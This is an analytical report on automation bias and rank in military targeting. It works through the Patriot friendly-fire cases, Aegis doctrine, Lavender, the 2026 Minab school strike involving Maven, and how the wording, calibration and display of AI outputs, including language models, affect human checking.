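Aviation researchers call the difference in authority between a captain and the rest of the crew an authority gradient. When it is steep, juniors hesitate to speak up. In December 1999 a Korean Air cargo jet took off at night from Stansted, near London, with a fault in the captain's attitude indicator, the instrument that shows how far an aircraft is tilting. The first officer's indicator was working, and an alarm sounded because the two readings differed. The flight engineer called out "bank". The captain kept rolling the aircraft to the left, and the first officer said nothing. The aircraft crashed, killing all four people on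 board.

The captain was relying on a faulty machine, while the junior first officer had the correct reading in front of him. British investigators could not tell whether the first officer had failed to look at it or had looked and kept quiet, and only keeping quiet would be an effect of rank.

A larger set of cases shows the same pattern. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 airline accidents in which crew errors had played a part. In 31 of them, someone had failed to notice or challenge another crew member's error. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Captains may take the harder flights themselves, which could explain some of the difference.

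Questioning a decision-support system's output can mean contradicting a colonel who has adopted it, even though the system has no rank. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, argues that people also defer to a machine because they see it as an expert, and that an inexperienced leader may defer more than an experienced one.

### Orders that fix how much to trust

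An order can determine how far a staff relies on software even if it never mentions trust. If a proper check takes one officer 20 minutes, five officers who each work ten hours can check 150 targets a day. If their commander demands 750 targets a day, they have time to check at most one in five, however sceptical they are of the software.

Commanders can also fix the decision itself in advance, for example by ruling that a score of 90 is enough to put a building on the list. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that software can then apply one human judgement to many cases, which gives organisations a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. They doubt that this suits most of war, where data are poor and each situation needs its own judgement, so they expect armed forces to need more judgement from junior people. But organisations may fix decisions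 in advance even where they shouldn't, as happened with Patriot.

### How the US Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot has two main firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and objects are easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

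In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to direct every step of the defence. Experts still dispute how many Scuds they stopped, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 that warned against relying on automatic mode, and says he "got nowhere" with the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues cite Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

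The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that this approach would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft.

| Way of counting | Errors | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per coalition sortie | 2 | 41,000 | 0.005% |
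| Per Patriot engagement | 2 | 11 | 18% |

Patriot's lower row is more relevant to a crew about to fire than its record by sortie, which looks superb, because the crew needed to know how often its targets were really missiles. The same reasoning applied in the invented town with only two military buildings.

### The Tornado and the Hornet

A British Tornado was the first aircraft Patriot shot down in that war, on 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened. Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and a Tornado descending to its base in Kuwait met them. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic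 identification query, most likely because a power failure had disabled its transponder without any warning to the crew.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They could not see the full airspace picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. They fired, and both airmen died. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

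American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody. It is doubtful that the crew showed automation bias, since they had hardly any evidence against the classification and no time to look for more.

The Army did have such evidence. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests. Hawley's warning was 11 years old. The Army as a whole therefore relied on Patriot more than its accuracy warranted, although it is hard to name anyone who decided that it should. Programmers chose broad criteria to avoid missing a missile, trainers taught speed because ballistic missiles are fast, and planners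 sent a battery to war before all its equipment had arrived. Together these choices, each defensible by itself, left the crew little reason to hold fire.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to restore a second check before firing. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard depended on everyone remembering that the batteries were still in automatic mode. On 2 April a false track appeared, which Hawley attributes to interference between radars' signals. By his account, an officer in the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile, only White's Hornet.

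According to The Washington Post, Central Command's summary says simply that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details. It is therefore less clear in the Hornet case than in the Tornado case that people were doing what their organisation had taught them.

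The accounts of discipline also differ. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts may be right if somebody senior rejected the board's recommendation.

### Similar automation in the Navy

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, but Kahn and colleagues find that the Navy taught its sailors to use it quite differently.

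| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that fires unless someone stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Preferred way of working | Automatic by default, under the 2002 guidance | Sailors decide |
| Who identifies a track | Mostly the software, with a small crew watching | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
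| Emphasis in training | Rote drills, speed and trust in the system | Equipment can fail, and the sailor is responsible |

A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that if an aircraft doesn't answer an identification query, the identification equipment itself may be faulty. It tells officers to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, but says they must assume it is an enemy if time is short. Under that rule, sailors may fire at a friendly aircraft even if they distrust their equipment.

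The accidents are consistent with this difference in doctrine. Patriot crews acted on wrong classifications in 2003, while the crew of the Vincennes misreported correct measurements in 1988. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. But they compare only a handful of accidents, and doctrine was not the only difference between the services. Patriot crews in 2003 were expecting ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than most aircraft do. Old manuals also show only what the Navy told its sailors to do, not what they did at sea.

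A more recent accident on an Aegis ship shows what can go wrong when people make the final decision. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier strike group over the Red Sea. The jet's two airmen ejected, and a second missile narrowly missed another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, the captain had "low situational awareness" and his team could not restore it.

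Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports the Navy's finding that a lack of "forceful backup", its term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake, contributed to the incident. People also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A service that prefers human decisions to automatic ones depends heavily on juniors who will correct their captain, so its main weakness may be a hierarchy that discourages them from speaking up, rather than too much trust in software.

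### Options that never reach the commander

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is about options that people in the chain never see, whereas in the cases so far they had at least seen the item they got wrong. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. The commander can approve or refuse it. He can't choose the building the program ranked second, because it isn't on his screen, and he may not realise that one analyst would have preferred to keep watching.

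Talbert insists that this is not automation bias, by which he means giving a machine's recommendation too much weight among visible options. This report's definition also includes missing what the machine did not flag, so some of his cases would count. But he is right that a different person may be at fault. If the software shows an analyst 70 of 100 hidden launchers, she will find only 70 even if she judges every alert perfectly. Finding the other 30 depends on whoever designed the filter, or on someone who still looks at the raw footage.

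Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team used software to search a hotel's surveillance feeds for a man from the opposing team. The man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the program ranked that camera's feed below others with stronger matches. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had gone. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof. He also cites public reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew fire away from real weapons, a reminder that an opponent can learn what a filter detects.

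Commanders have never seen every option. A staff officer who briefs three plans has usually dropped several others, and Talbert accepts that the failure is old and that AI speeds it up. Software might make the filtering easier to inspect, because it can keep a complete list of the options it rejected, whereas a staff officer may forget some. The commander would still need a reason to ask for the list and time to read it.

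Talbert distinguishes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns from the triage trap because, he says, Patriot crews trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. The British inquiry mentions no such observation in the Tornado case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had an incomplete air picture, which puts them closer to the commander in the triage trap than Talbert suggests.

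### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender, the program the Israeli military used to list suspected fighters in Gaza, is probably the best-known alleged case of a military staff deferring to a machine. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war, officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, though they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten.

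The army denied this. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The researchers who tested the West Point cadets also doubt the reports of such quick approvals. Talbert calls the reports politically contested and says his argument does not depend on them. Outsiders can't check either account against the army's records.

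Later reporting focused more on commanders' decisions. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that, on the first day of the war, the Israeli high command had issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even against low-ranking fighters. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it still acted lawfully. Abraham's sources had also said that the army could change the number of names on the program's list by defining a Hamas operative more or less broadly.

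An invented example shows how much such a threshold can matter. A program scores 1,000 people above 90, and 950 of them are fighters. It scores another 4,000 between 70 and 90, and 2,800 of those are fighters.

| Threshold the commander sets | Names listed | Wrong names | Time per name for the same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 70 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 2 minutes |

If the commander lowers the threshold from 90 to 70, the list contains 25 times as many wrong names, and each analyst has a fifth of the time to find them. The analyst's trust in the program need not change. So the figure of 20 seconds, even if accurate, may reflect the officers' orders more than their belief in the program.

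The limit on how many civilians a commander may put at risk is a different kind of threshold, because it does not concern whether the target is a fighter. A program that identified fighters perfectly would not have made that limit stricter. Critics who attribute the deaths in Gaza mainly to automation bias therefore risk excusing the people who set the limits. An army's statement that humans made every decision also does not show that they had time to make each one well.

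### How rank can restrain deference

Rank also lets one person stop a whole organisation from trusting a machine, which no individual operator could do so quickly. After the Hornet was shot down, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

An organisation can prescribe too little reliance on a machine as well as too much, and that restraint could have let missiles through. Patriot had just engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged at least eight of those engagements successful. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the order in effect stopped Patriot from defending against them. He calls it lucky that no more missiles came.

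Personal responsibility gives a captain good reason to question his displays if he knows that an inquiry will judge him by what he could have known. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators called one commanding officer's decision to fire on friendly jets neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. U.S. Fleet Forces Command says that the Navy has taken "appropriate accountability actions" over that deployment's accidents.

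The captain of the Gettysburg fired even though he knew he would have to answer for the decision. Responsibility gives people a reason to doubt a machine only if the rules allow them to act on the doubt. Nobody blamed the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had followed their rules. If they had held fire and a real missile had hit their radar, they would have had to explain why they ignored their training. Hawley is scathing about the US requirement for "positive human control". He says officials consider it met by little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

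Legal review may catch more errors, because a lawyer asks different questions. In Israel, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets before a commander decides. If three reviewers all rely on the same wrong record, they all miss the errors in it. A fourth who works from other evidence and catches half of all errors would cut the share that passes from 100 per cent to 50. But a lawyer who takes the description "army depot" from the same record, and considers only whether striking a depot there would be lawful, catches none.

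Professional norms can change too. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications, and Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. He still finds the training too short and says that crews move to other jobs before they become really proficient. He contrasts them with crews on nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, who maintain what he calls "intelligent wariness". Those crews also have ranks, but even a junior sailor on a flight deck can stop a landing by reporting that the deck is not clear.

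## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the US database of record still listed the school as a military site. Press accounts differ on whether staff trusted their software too much or commanders ignored its warnings. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

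### The attack and the death toll

According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Iranian authorities reported the first strikes at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Satellite images showed at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. Bloomberg reported in a September investigation that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school building and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times carried the investigation as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

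President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had struck the school. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. According to ProPublica, the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault. Two people then told The Washington Post much the same, according to its article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

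Reported death tolls differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites figures from the investigative outlet Drop Site News, Straight Arrow News cites Amnesty International's, and Aydogan (2026) cites those of Iranian state media.

| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
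| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

State media count 48 more children than Drop Site but 12 fewer teachers, so the higher total can't simply be the lower one plus later deaths. The local prosecutor also gave 156 dead and 120 children, and the matching totals may all come from his list. ABNA's *Thomas Massie affirme que Pete Hegseth pourrait quitter ses fonctions* reports that in November Representative Thomas Massie broke the 156 down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. His list adds up to 155 without the unborn child.

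### A record about ten years out of date

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base form one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

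Bloomberg reported in June that one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the database of record. Nobody had to re-examine the database entry in response, so the remarks did not amount to a challenge to it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the record.

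The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its intended replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

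The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. Perhaps nobody looked closely at the imagery, or somebody did and mistook the playground for part of a barracks because the record listed the site as military.

Reports also differ on what the record contained. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Bloomberg's sources described it as an IRGC facility. Both accounts could be right, since a record can list a site's owner and function separately.

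### From the record to the target list

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that staff had only days to assess and approve the targets.

The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign. According to Bloomberg, staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes.

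On this account, the software ranked an entry that already carried a wrong label. It did not discover the site or classify it. The entry then went to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout.

It is unclear whether anyone vetted the target. Vetting is optional under current American doctrine, according to The Decoder, although a former senior intelligence official called skipping it unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

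### What the press reported, from March to September

The earliest accounts blamed people. According to Newser, former military officials and others told Semafor in March that analysts had missed small changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked the school or never entered it in US databases. The New York Times reported that Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

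CNN put more of the blame on senior commanders. On 7 July it reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged intelligence on some Iranian targets as years old and in need of rechecking. Three sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the three said the reason was "expediency", a claim Cohen repeated in CNN's follow-up, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

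In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that smaller failures had accumulated. They mentioned old intelligence, haste and staff cuts, and said some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

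| Account | Main explanation | Who erred |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor and The New York Times, March | Analysts missed the school or left old data in place | Intelligence staff |
| CNN, July | Commanders bypassed warnings that records were old | Senior commanders |
| Bloomberg, September | Several failures, including too much reliance on Maven | People at many levels |
| Palantir | The data were bad and the software was not to blame | Whoever kept the data |

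Bloomberg's sources were closest to the investigation, so their account deserves the most weight, but nobody outside the investigation can check it against the investigators' report. Most of the parties also have interests to protect. An officer might prefer to blame the software, and Palantir has a product to sell. The most reliable claim is that the record was old and wrong, because the accounts agree on it.

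### Whether staff relied on Maven too much

If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff at Central Command took the absence of an alert to mean that someone or something had checked the record. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

That inference works only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 records on a list are out of date, and an officer believes that the software flags 80 of them and never flags a current one. He would put the chance that an unflagged record is out of date at 20 in 920, or about 2 per cent. If the software does not check for age, the chance is still 10 per cent.

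Palantir's denial does not refute this explanation, because automation bias is a mistake by users and can happen even when software does what its makers promised. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users often come to expect more than a contract promises.

Bloomberg could not establish why staff expected Maven to catch stale information. If a trainer or manual had told them it would, their expectation was reasonable and the organisation was at fault. If they assumed it because the system looked modern and drew on so many sources, automation bias is a fair description.

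They probably also had access to contrary evidence. ProPublica cites visual investigations that found that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. If checking a target on a public map takes a minute, one person could check 1,000 targets in about 17 hours. But staff on classified networks may not have had such maps readily available, and maps can be wrong too.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

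Simple deference to machines does not easily explain CNN's account, because one of the machine outputs was a warning. A commander who did whatever the software advised would have sent the record back for checking. The bypass also seems to have been deliberate. According to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian article about the CNN report, a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the strike list.

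"Expediency" suggests that commanders approved the target because they did not want to wait. Someone who favours the automation-bias explanation could answer that they chose between two machine outputs, and followed a recommendation to strike despite having seen a warning that the record was old. That looks like strong automation bias in the sense of Jovchevski and colleagues, but the explanation would require commanders to have approved the target because they trusted the recommendation.

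For the same reason, "algorithm aversion" may not be the right term for what the commanders did. Nobody has reported that they thought the warnings were wrong, and they may have believed the warnings and accepted the risk.

Dismissing a warning about old intelligence may have seemed reasonable for each target separately. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Such warnings may therefore have been common. Suppose 500 of 1,000 targets carry a warning, and 10 of those 500 have become civilian buildings. A commander who dismisses any single warning has a 98 per cent chance of being right, but if he dismisses all of them, he orders strikes on ten civilian buildings.

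Analysts had not had time to update every record, and they reportedly refreshed mobile and higher-threat targets first. This order helps them locate targets that move, such as missile launchers, but makes them more likely to miss a change in how a building is used. Because buildings would still be there a week later, commanders could have left the doubtful ones off the first day's list, though they would have lost some of the surprise they wanted.

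CNN and Bloomberg could both be right. A senior officer might have approved the entry despite a warning, and staff later in the process might then have seen it in Maven without the warning and assumed it was sound. No published account establishes that this happened, or that the platform with the warnings was Maven.

### The official record and the hurry

Deference to an official record explains more of the reported facts than deference to a machine does. People wrote the entry and failed to correct it. Reviewers trusted it because it was in the database of record, and having several reviewers adds little protection when they all rely on the same wrong entry. Much the same thing happened before the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, without any AI. Whether Minab is called a human error or an AI error matters less than it might seem, because the error began with people and software helped it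 get through quickly.

Haste removed chances to find the error but cannot have created it, because the error was about ten years old. This explanation also puts responsibility higher up, on whoever set the number of targets and the deadline.

Maven may have made the haste possible. Without it, staff might have prepared fewer targets and left out the school, although they might still have included it because the IRGC's navy was a high priority. Slower work would have helped only if somebody had used the time to check sources other than the record.

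In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not binding, and the US Department of Defense declined to comment on it.

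### The cuts to the civilian-harm team

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian deaths. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, checked no-strike lists and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. About 200 people did this work at its peak, according to ProPublica. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the effort, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon refilled "a handful" of those posts for the Iran campaign, ProPublica reports.

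No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg's sources attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

If a review took 20 minutes, ten people working ten hours a day could have covered 1,000 targets in less than four days, while one person would have needed more than a month. Even the full team might have missed the school if it had started from the same database. Its main advantage was that it looked for civilians, which made it more likely to consult maps, photographs or people who knew the town.

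It is not publicly known whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, someone must have ignored the list or failed to check the targets against it. Checking would not have flagged the school if it was missing from the list. Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

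### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Several records, if they exist and become public, would help decide between the accounts.

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The log of warnings for the Minab entry | Whether a warning appeared, and who bypassed it |
| The screens later reviewers saw | Whether they saw the warning or only a clean entry |
| Maven's manuals and training courses | Whether anyone told staff that it checked for old data |
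| The vetting file | Whether agencies checked the target, and with what evidence |
| Results for other old records | How often a second look led staff to drop a target |

The log would be the most useful evidence. If it shows that a named officer approved the entry despite a warning, CNN's explanation would be largely right for that decision. If the entry never had a warning, the explanation that staff deferred to the record would be stronger, and staff reliance on Maven to find the problem would matter more.

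The last row would help measure the effect of haste. If staff had re-checked 200 old records before the war and dropped 20 of the targets, commanders would have had good reason to expect about one in ten of the unchecked targets to be wrong too. If staff had dropped none, the decision to go ahead would look less reckless, though still unlucky.

### The investigation since March

In March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it", as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports. The general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

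The military usually assesses a notable strike in three stages. It finished the first two within a week, and they indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this third stage. One of them blamed "damage control" by Pentagon officials who remembered an embarrassing DIA assessment of earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said instead that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

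In October advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report on the strike would not come out before the midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

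By 22 November the US government had still not stated the cause, according to an article in The Atlantic summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Trump had conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

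### Changes to Maven and to targeting

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

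Central Command also now uses more public information in targeting and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The public information could be the more valuable change because it does not depend on the database of record. A program that only compares entries within that database might miss the error if every entry for a school is labeled as a naval facility.

The new checks do much of what some staff reportedly believed Maven was already doing in February. They make that belief more accurate, but they may also encourage staff to rely on the software to catch errors it still can't find. If CNN's account is right, a lack of warnings was not the main problem at Minab, so more warnings will help only if commanders act on them.

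Maven still cannot correct the database of record on its own. If it flags a building as a probable school, a person has to get the entry changed, or the next planner who opens it may find the old label.

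## How the wording and display of an output affect checking

Since the strike on Minab, Maven has been able to recheck the intelligence behind a target. Whether an officer then looks into a doubtful entry depends partly on what the screen shows. The same evidence about a building can appear as a label, a number, a dated source, a reason or a place on a list, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

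### Five displays of one warehouse

Suppose a program concludes that the warehouse at the edge of the invented town stores rockets. It could display that conclusion in several ways.

| Display | What the officer sees | What he can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Rocket store" | Nothing, unless he opens another file |
| Probability | "Rocket store, 70%" | Whether 70 per cent is enough for his decision |
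| Source and date | "Rocket store: informant, 1 March; database entry, nine years old" | Whether the evidence is recent and from separate sources |
| Stated reason | "Rocket store: trucks unload long crates at night" | Whether the reason supports the conclusion |
| Ranked list | "Third of 40 targets" | How it compares with the targets above and below it |

A bare label looks the same whether the program gives it a probability of 55 or 99 per cent. Displaying the probability shows the officer that difference, but not where to look for a mistake. Seeing that the entry is nine years old does help him find one, because he can ask whether anyone has been there since. The stated reason also helps, since he may notice that furniture dealers receive long crates too.

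A ranked list can mislead because it doesn't show how far apart the items are. The first and second targets may be almost equal while the third is far weaker. An officer may also read the ranking as an order of certainty when it is based on something else. Maven can rank targets by strategic importance, so a building that probably holds no rockets could come first because it would matter a great deal if it did.

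### When a probability is calibrated

A displayed probability is calibrated if outputs marked with it turn out to be right the stated share of the time. Only tests can establish this, as with the tank detection marked 85 per cent.

A calibrated probability can still be useless. If 20 of a town's 100 buildings are military, a program that prints "20%" beside every building is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help anyone tell which buildings are military.

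A more serious problem is that calibration is an average over the test conditions. Suppose testers examine 1,000 detections marked 85 per cent, most of them from the desert.

| Where the images came from | Detections marked 85% | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 800 | 736 | 92% |
| Town | 200 | 114 | 57% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

The testers can truthfully report that the score is well calibrated. If the army then fights mainly in towns, a detection marked 85 per cent will be right only 57 per cent of the time. Separate figures for desert and town would solve this, but only for conditions that someone has tested.

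*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of models that find flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston might not work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. The paper adds that operators can't always see when performance has dropped.

The number can also be wrong when the images look the same but targets are rarer. A label of "69%" beside each flag would have been calibrated in the invented town with 20 military buildings, but in the town with two, only about 16 per cent of the flags would be right.

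Some questions can't be answered with near certainty. Probasco and colleagues compare them to a coin toss, where a thousand earlier tosses can show that the coin is fair but not how it will land next. If an enemy commander has not yet decided whether to attack tomorrow, more satellite images can't raise the probability of an attack to 99 per cent, and an officer who sees such a figure should ask how the program arrived at it.

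### Language models in intelligence work

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce whole paragraphs. They learn which words tend to follow others by processing large amounts of text, and can write "we assess with high confidence" because intelligence reports often contain that phrase. NATO defines "likely" as a range of probabilities, but the word has that meaning in a model's draft only if somebody has tested how often the model's "likely" statements come true.

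In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, lists staff work that language models could do, such as summarising intelligence, proposing courses of action, and drafting situation reports and parts of operations orders. Perry suggests treating the models as junior lieutenants who are capable but need constant evaluation. The comparison is useful, but a lieutenant who doesn't understand his subject often writes a vague or clumsy report, which warns his superior, while a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Probasco and colleagues worry that conversation in ordinary language also encourages operators to think of a system as a human companion and to give it tasks it hasn't been tested on.

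The best-known military example is Claude within Maven. Defense One reported in March 2026 that Claude was an add-on that Maven could work without, and that it did not directly recommend targets. This makes it unlikely that Claude "chose" the school in Minab, but an interface can still affect how people check its output. If an officer asks for a summary of naval sites and the answer doesn't say how old the entries are, the officer has less reason to doubt them.

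The public evidence is better for deepCOM, a German tool for searching and summarising reports. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers 50 news articles and half an hour to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Fourteen had the tool's AI functions and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers scored their answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had taken almost four hours on average.

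The soldiers with AI did better overall. The gain was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured, and was not significant on questions that required an argument from ambiguous material. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts', though they were no more confident in those estimates than the other group.

Two of the questions were tricks. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, when none had. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. It linked to the full text of its sources, so soldiers could have discovered the mistakes by reading them, but they had little time to do so, with only half an hour for the whole task.

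Officers at the US Army War College have tried language models in war games. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember material beyond a limited amount of text. In a game in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, a system then running GPT-4o on a classified network, for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. When the players noticed this half an hour later, one of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay."

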